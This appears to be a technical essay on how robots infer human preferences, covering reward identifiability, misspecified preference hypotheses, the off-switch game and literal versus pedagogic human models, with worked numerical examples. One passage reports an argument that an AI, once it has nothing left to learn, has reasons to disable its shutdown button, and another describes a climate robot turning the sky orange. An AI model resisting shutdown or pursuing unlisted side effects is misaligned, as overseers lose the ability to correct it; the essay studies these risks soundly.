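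Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, behaviour in the old environment is compatible with any average reward for that action in the new one. The result depends on letting the reward vary with the outcome. A designer can avoid the problem by making the reward depend only on the state and the action, but then the robot will assume that toast is worth 1 in any toaster.

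If the environment stays the same, however, Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy. Their results assume that the robot has unlimited data and is exactly right about the process that produced it. In practice, demonstrations are few, and people are seldom either perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational.

### What questions can add

The robot can learn some of what the woman's behaviour leaves open by asking her questions. Instead of watching whole breakfasts, it could ask her to compare fragments of behaviour as short as a single step, such as whether one minute with the milk on the table is better or worse than nothing. Skalse and colleagues prove that these comparisons determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment, if her errors follow the Boltzmann formula. Comparisons between complete courses of action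 still leave some potential shaping undetected.

If she answered perfectly every time, the robot would learn only the order of her preferences. It might know that she ranks golden toast above cereal and cereal above burnt toast, but not what chance of burning she would accept. Because she makes errors, the robot can ask the same question repeatedly, count how often she contradicts herself, and work out how strongly she prefers one option to the other.

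That would be unpleasant. The questions are also odd, because the woman has to judge a minute with the milk on the table without thinking about what comes next. If she answers "better" because milk on the table usually means coffee is coming, her answer reintroduces the ambiguity.

### Preferences that are not on the list

Everything so far assumes that the true θ is among the possibilities the robot considers. Russell describes a robot that is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25¢ and 75¢ to the human, and that a paperclip and a staple together are worth $1. She actually values a paperclip at 12¢. With more evidence, the robot becomes certain that the value is 25¢, the closest value it considers possible.

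He explains that the robot attributes her behaviour to mistakes. The robot offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. If a paperclip were worth 25¢, she would have turned down $1 to keep 75¢, a mistake costing her 25¢. If it were worth 30¢, she would have turned down $1.20 to keep 70¢, a mistake costing her 50¢. If the robot assumes that the odds of a mistake halve with every 5¢ it costs, the refusal has a probability of 1 in 33 at 25¢ and 1 in 1,025 at 30¢. One refusal therefore multiplies the odds of 25¢ over 30¢ by about 31, and a second raises the factor to nearly a thousand.

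If this robot must choose between making 90 staples and making 40 paperclips and 80 staples, it chooses the mixed batch and she loses 4. The robot with a mean of 0.223 would have made the same choice, but it was uncertain about her preferences and so had a reason to ask. This robot has no reason to ask because it expects to learn nothing from her answer.

The robot could have noticed that something was wrong. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another, so it can favour 25¢ even though 25¢ explains her behaviour very badly. Three refusals in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 36,000 under the robot's best hypothesis. A robot that checked this figure should start to doubt its list of hypotheses, although it would not know what to add. The check also needs a realistic model of her mistakes, since a robot that expects her to be erratic can explain anything she does.

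Sometimes the missing preference has a different form. In Russell's example, the human values paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends, which no single number can describe. If the robot's estimate settles at the average, 31¢, it will make 90 staples every day. On Saturday those staples are worth $18 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth $72.

The worst case is when the robot's model of the human's preferences leaves out something she cares about. Suppose she has been dividing 90 minutes equally between making staples, making paperclips and tidying the workshop, and each activity is worth the square root of the minutes spent on it. The total value to her is 3√30, or about 16.4. A robot that takes over the work without accounting for tidiness will spend 45 minutes on each product. The value it calculates from staples and paperclips alone rises from 11.0 to 13.4, but the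 value to her falls from 16.4 to 13.4. Better estimates of how much she values staples and paperclips would not prevent this loss.

Russell proposes a robot that allows for an unlimited number of unknown attributes that might matter to the human. If the attributes it knew about could not explain her decisions, it would infer that another was involved and try to work out which. In 2019 he knew of no working robot of this kind. Rohin Shah, who summarised the book for the *Alignment Newsletter*, describes a related idea in which the robot starts with simple hypotheses and adds more complex ones as the simple ones fail. Shah thinks this could work in principle but may take too much computation.

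The method also depends on her making some decision that the robot can't explain. One of Russell's examples is a robot that manages the climate and turns the sky orange because this slightly improves rainfall and temperature. The colour of the sky was not on its list. But people have never been able to choose the colour of the sky, so nothing they did would have suggested that they cared about it. Putting it on the list would not be enough either, because, as Skalse and colleagues show, behaviour reveals next to nothing about the reward in situations that the person could never have reached. The more a robot can do that she can't, the more of these situations it can bring about.

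### What caution is worth

Shah points out that in the off-switch game, a more uncertain robot defers more readily but is less useful. In the toaster example, if the two possibilities are equally likely, toast is worth 1 on average, so a robot that serves cereal to be safe gets 0.5 less on average each morning. Asking the woman once how she likes her toast would be better than always serving toast or always serving cereal. The robot could then serve toast when it is worth 1.8 and cereal, worth 0.5, otherwise, for an average of 1.15.

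When the robot has nothing more to learn, its best policy depends only on the average reward function, however wide its posterior is. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this to argue against relying on uncertainty for safety. As Shah summarises the argument, the robot will eventually have no useful information left to gain and will then treat its average estimate as a fixed objective, which gives it the usual reasons to disable a shutdown button. Shah replies that this is a problem only if the robot's belief is wrong, since a robot that had learned properly would already know that people don't want to be killed.

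That reply is reasonable for preferences that people reveal all the time, but weaker for those they have had no occasion to reveal, because the robot's estimate of those comes entirely from its prior. Ryan Carey argues that a shutdown button is a last resort, so it should not depend on the robot's beliefs being right.

Caution therefore helps when the robot can still learn something before it commits itself, and when it has reason to think that its list is incomplete. A sensible rule might be to ask before bringing about anything that the human has never had the chance to choose or avoid. A robot that followed this rule would have asked about the sky, but it would also ask about trivial things, such as every new brand of jam.

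## Deciding whether to assume that the human is signalling

Before a robot asks a question, it has to interpret what the human has already done, and the meaning of an action can depend on whether she intended it as a signal. In the block game, with a prior of 0.2 for the low shape, a side block raises the probability of that shape to 1/3 if she is just building and to 1 if she is signalling. To choose between these interpretations, a designer needs to know how people behave around a learning robot.

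### What people do when a learner is watching

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people showing it to someone else, in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, people moved across a grid to one of three goals. The researchers paid half of them for reaching the right goal and the other half according to how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, some routes were clearer than others. One of these goals lay up and to the right of the start, and going up first was less ambiguous because somebody who went right first might have been heading for a different goal. For these two goals, people who were showing a partner their goal took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were only doing the task. The route should hardly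 have mattered to either group, because reaching the goal was enough to reveal it.

In the second experiment, people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a yellow goal. White tiles were safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or lost the person 2 points when stepped on, which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. Half also knew that another person would watch their route and then have to cross a different grid.

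People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered over several safe colours and often walked back and forth between them. They returned to already visited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A single step on an orange tile could be a mistake, but someone who keeps going back to it is clearly not losing 2 points each time. In this grid, the detours did not measurably lower their scores.

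*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) found that people will also take risks to signal. The experiment's grid had "jumper" tiles, which sometimes carried a person over the next tile. Strong jumpers did so three times in four and weak ones one time in four. Landing on a red tile lost the person 10 points. Trying to jump over one therefore lost 2.5 points on average with a strong jumper and 7.5 with a weak one, so anyone who tried it probably knew that the jumpers were strong. Of the 80 participants, those who had to show a partner which kind of jumper they had jumped more often, and more of their jumps were risky. They won 50 points if the partner answered correctly and lost 50 otherwise, so a risky jump with a strong jumper was worth taking if it raised the partner's chance of answering correctly by more than 2.5 percentage points.

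In all these experiments, the researchers asked people to show something and paid them if the partner learned it. The partner was also presented as a person. The results show that people can signal through ordinary actions and will do so when they have a reason. It is less clear whether they do so unprompted in front of a robot. In the cooking pilot with virtual robots, many participants said they had behaved much the same whether or not the robot was designed to expect teaching.

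A learner can also benefit from teaching without recognising it. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) played the 464 recorded tile demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe. Some of these observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to show them the colours. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high when the demonstrator really was trying to show the colours, but only 1.14 times as high when the observer had been told about it. These effects would raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86% and 82% respectively. In the jumper experiment, which had 320 observers, the odds more than doubled when the demonstrator was trying to teach, and telling observers about it had no detectable effect. Most of the benefit came from what the demonstrators did, which a literal robot can use too.

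### Ranking the right and wrong assumptions

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer for a robot that doesn't know whether its user is signalling. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is forbidden, and then sees the human take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, raises this probability to 2/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is pedagogic, raises it to 1. If the robot's assumption is wrong, its probability is too high if it is pragmatic and too low if it is literal.

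To compare these mistakes in general, let H₀ be the literal human and R₀ the literal robot, which is the best response to H₀. Let H₁ be the pedagogic human, who does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ would. Finally, let R₁ be the pragmatic robot, which is the best response to H₁. If U(H, R) is the payoff that the two share, then:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
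- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

Together, these lines show that a pragmatic robot with a literal human never does better than a literal robot with a pedagogic human. The proof holds for any game with a shared payoff, including one where the payoff is how accurately the robot infers the reward. The human doesn't have to teach well, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot.

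Milli and Dragan describe the first pair as always doing worse, but the inequalities also allow it to do equally well. In the original paperclip game, the robot's best response is the same whether the human signals or behaves like an expert, so a wrong assumption about her does not reduce the reward.

The two pairs in the theorem also contain different humans, and a designer can choose only the robot. The ranking guarantees that a literal robot earns at least U(H₀, R₀) with either kind of human, while a pragmatic robot may earn only U(H₀, R₁), the lowest payoff in the chain. A designer who knows nothing about the users and wants to protect against the worst case should therefore build the literal robot. A designer who has an idea of how many users signal should compare the two robots' average payoffs, but the theorem doesn't determine which is higher.

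### How many users have to signal

The block game gives one example of these averages. The prior for the low shape is again 0.2, and the human and robot together earn 2 for the right shape and 0 for the wrong one. The pedagogic human uses the code that the pragmatic robot expects, placing a side block for the low shape and a top block for the tall one.

| | Literal human | Pedagogic human |
|---|---|---|
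| **Literal robot** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 1.2 | 2 |

The literal robot always finishes the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time with either human. The pragmatic robot is always right with a pedagogic human. With a literal human, it builds every low shape correctly but spoils half the tall ones, so its average score is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

If a share p of users signal, the pragmatic robot gets an average of 1.2 + 0.8p, while the literal robot gets 1.6. Choosing the wrong robot for a user loses 0.4, whether or not that user signals. The theorem is correct here, since the pragmatic robot gets only 1.2 when nobody signals, but the two robots do equally well when half the users signal, and the pragmatic robot does better when more than half do.

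The break-even share depends on the prior. If the low shape has a prior b below 1/3, the pragmatic robot needs a share of

p > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

This is 14% at b = 0.3 and 78% at b = 0.1. A strong prior for the tall shape makes the pragmatic robot harder to justify, because more users must signal to make up for the tall shapes it spoils for users who don't signal. If b is above 1/3, both robots give the same replies, so the designer doesn't have to choose.

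### A test on recorded demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations, which came from 60 participants and covered all eight reward functions. For each demonstration, a literal robot and a pragmatic robot each chose the reward function to which it assigned the highest probability. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time.

For the pedagogic human, they used the model that Ho and colleagues had published in 2018. Its human maximises the usual reward r plus a bonus for convincing a literal observer:

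r′ = r + κ [b_{t+1}(θ) − b_t(θ)],

where b_t(θ) is the observer's probability for the true reward function at step t, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Unlike the human in an assistance game, she values the observer's belief for its own sake.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic one with teachers. Although not statistically significant, this difference contradicts the first line of the proof, in which the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal one with a pedagogic human. The proof depends on teachers behaving like the model, and evidently the real ones did not. When Milli and Dragan replaced the real demonstrations with ones simulated from the model, the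 pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with teachers, as expected.

Milli and Dragan's main explanation is that people differ in how much they teach. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the participants who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. In their simulations of teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

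In another model, a person chooses each step pedagogically with probability α and literally otherwise. The value of α that best fitted the teachers as a group was 0.5. When all the simulated teachers had this α, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each had the α that best fitted one of the real participants, its accuracy fell to 90%. These individual values tended to cluster in two groups. The pragmatic robot is therefore more accurate when everyone chooses pedagogically about half the time than when some people do so often and others rarely.

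This accounts for only part of the result. A loss of about ten percentage points would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead of the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. Milli and Dragan consider this the better reason to prefer the literal robot, since it seems to work despite departures nobody has identified.

The model's settings may also have affected the result. Ho and colleagues chose them because the simulated routes looked like people's routes, and a pragmatic robot with other settings might have done better. *Communication in Action* compares literal and pragmatic observer models on the same demonstrations and reports much the same pattern as for human observers, with a large gain from real teaching and a small one from interpreting it as teaching. Ho and colleagues scored each colour separately, whereas Milli and Dragan counted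 only whether the whole reward function was right. The differences between literal and pragmatic models are small and in opposite directions in the two analyses, so the tile data give little reason to expect that a pragmatic robot will understand teachers better.

### Why a better model of people may not help

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of the human did not make it better at inferring the reward. They used the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' steps far better than either pure model, even with α as low as 0.01 or as high as 0.99.

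They explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations, which we can set in the kitchen. A robot sees what the woman reaches for first on nine mornings. On three coffee mornings she takes the grinder twice and a mug once. On six tea mornings she takes a mug twice and the teapot four times. Two models of her agree that on coffee mornings she takes the grinder with probability 2/3 and a mug with probability 1/3, but they disagree about tea mornings:

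| On tea mornings | Mug | Teapot |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches her tea mornings exactly, and it makes the nine observations four times as probable as the second model does. But both models identify the drink correctly when she takes the grinder or the teapot, so only the three mug mornings test the robot's inferences. If the robot starts by thinking the two drinks equally likely, the first model leaves it at one half whenever she takes a mug. The second gives tea a probability of 2/3, and tea is in fact right on two of the three mug mornings. The probability that the robot assigns to the correct drinks on all three is therefore (1/2)³ = 0.125 with the first model, but 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148 with the second. (The paper has an extra factor of 2/3 in the last product, which would reverse the result. The corrected figure supports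 its claim.)

The less accurate model does better because its mistake happens to cancel another one. The robot's prior for tea is 1/2, but she drank tea on two mornings out of three. With a prior of 2/3, the first model would do better, by 0.148 to 0.128. But a real robot's model of a person is likely to contain several mistakes, and correcting one can expose the others. A model can also improve its predictions in ways unrelated to the goal, for example by learning how often she pauses.

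### The argument from control

Lazarski and Fisac reply that even a pragmatic robot with the wrong model of the human gives her more control over the outcome, because it responds more to her actions. In the block game with a prior of 0.2, she can get either shape from the robot once she knows which block to start with.

This advantage grows if the human can learn. A literal human who starts with the pragmatic robot earns 0.4 less per game than she would with the literal robot. Once she has learned the code, she earns 0.4 more. If she learns it after ten games, she has made up her losses by the twentieth and is better off from then on. With the literal robot, she stays at 1.6 however long she plays, unless the robot's prior changes.

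Lazarski and Fisac also claim that a pragmatic robot is less prone to the overconfidence that researchers have found in literal robots. Their example doesn't support this if the human is literal. She places a side block in 60% of games, and wants the low shape in only a third of those. A pragmatic robot that assumes perfect rationality is certain that she wants the low shape whenever she places a side block, and it is wrong two times in three. The literal robot gives the low shape a probability of 1/3, which matches how often she wants it.

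We can't decide between the two sides on the existing evidence, because each has measured something different. Milli and Dragan used demonstrations that people had recorded without any feedback from a robot, so those people couldn't discover how the robot would respond. Lazarski and Fisac calculated what robots would believe about model humans, and their calculations didn't allow for people misunderstanding the code.

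An experiment could have people play several dozen block games with either the literal or the pragmatic robot, with or without an explanation of how the robot interprets their actions. The average payoff over all the games would test whether the pragmatic robot's benefits outweigh its initial mistakes. The share of people who can produce both shapes at the end would test the claim about control. If most people still start half their tall shapes with a side block after dozens of games, Milli and Dragan's advice holds for this task. If most people learn to avoid this within a few games, the case for the literal robot is limited to products that people use once or twice.

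### Choosing for a particular robot

Before that experiment is done, a designer can learn about one robot's users by giving a sample of them known goals and recording what they do. The useful goals are those for which the two models of the human predict different actions, like the tall shape in the block game. Someone who begins five tall shapes in a row with a top block is probably signalling, since a literal human would do that only one time in 32. Classifying users individually matters because an average signalling rate of 50% could mean that everyone signals half the time or that half the users always signal. Milli and Dragan's simulations suggest that the second case is worse for a pragmatic robot.

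The next step is to run both robots on the same recordings, with goals and people that the designer did not use for tuning, and to compare the payoffs. How well each model predicts the recorded actions is a poor substitute, as the nine mornings show. A third candidate is a robot that allows for both kinds of human. If it thinks a share p of users signal, its probability for the low shape after a side block is

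b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − p)/2),

which is 0.625 when b = 0.2 and p = 0.7. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe a similar observer that infers the reward and the person's intention at the same time. It judged the real teachers more likely to be teaching than the people who were only doing the task. A robot could use this method to revise p for each user as it gets to know her. But the mixture model did not help in Milli and Dragan's test, so this robot has to earn its place in the comparison too.

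The designer should look separately at cases where the robot was nearly certain and wrong, since it won't ask for help in those cases. The robot may have misread the human's actions, or the human's preference may be missing from its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied the second problem with a robot arm that people corrected by hand. When a correction was a poor way of satisfying any preference on the list, the robot still learned from it, and often learned something the person hadn't meant. They made the robot learn less from corrections that no listed preference explained well, and this reduced the unintended learning in a study with people.

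The same remedy could make a literal robot discard good teaching. Walking back and forth over orange tiles is an inefficient way to reach the yellow goal under all eight reward functions, so the robot might dismiss it as irrelevant. The robot should check whether an action would make sense as a signal before ignoring it.

Designers can also change how people behave by telling them how the robot will interpret their actions. In the tile experiment, the pedagogic model was the better fit for 70% of the people asked to teach and only about 10% of the others. If the same shares applied to the block game, a pragmatic robot would earn 1.76 with users asked to teach and 1.28 with other users, compared with 1.6 for a literal robot. The instruction could be as short as "start with a block that only your shape needs". The designer should measure again after giving it, because people may not change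 what they do. Milli and Dragan suggest that simpler robots may be better overall if people find them easier to teach.

People can also say when they are teaching. *Communication in Action* describes an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult put a magnetic block on some paperclips in front of young children. Four-year-olds explored the block more, and tried harder to pick up paperclips with it, if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if she had placed it deliberately but silently. A robot could likewise use the pragmatic reading only after such a phrase or gesture, and the literal reading otherwise.

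When the robot still can't tell which reading is right, it can ask. In the block game with b = 0.2 and p = 0.7, a robot that has seen a side block expects to earn 1.25 by adding another. If it asked which shape she wanted, it would earn 2, so asking is worthwhile if answering reduces her reward by less than 0.75. At p = 0.5, where the robot has no reason to prefer either reading, this threshold rises to 1. The robot doesn't need to ask after a top block, so at p = 0.7 it would ask in about a third of games.

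The form of the robot's question matters too. *Show or Tell?* reports a teaching game in which language suffered more than demonstration when the teacher and learner perceived different things, although demonstrations were less likely to convey nuances. A robot whose camera view of the table differs from the human's might therefore do better to hold its block over the proposed spot and wait for her to nod than to ask in words.
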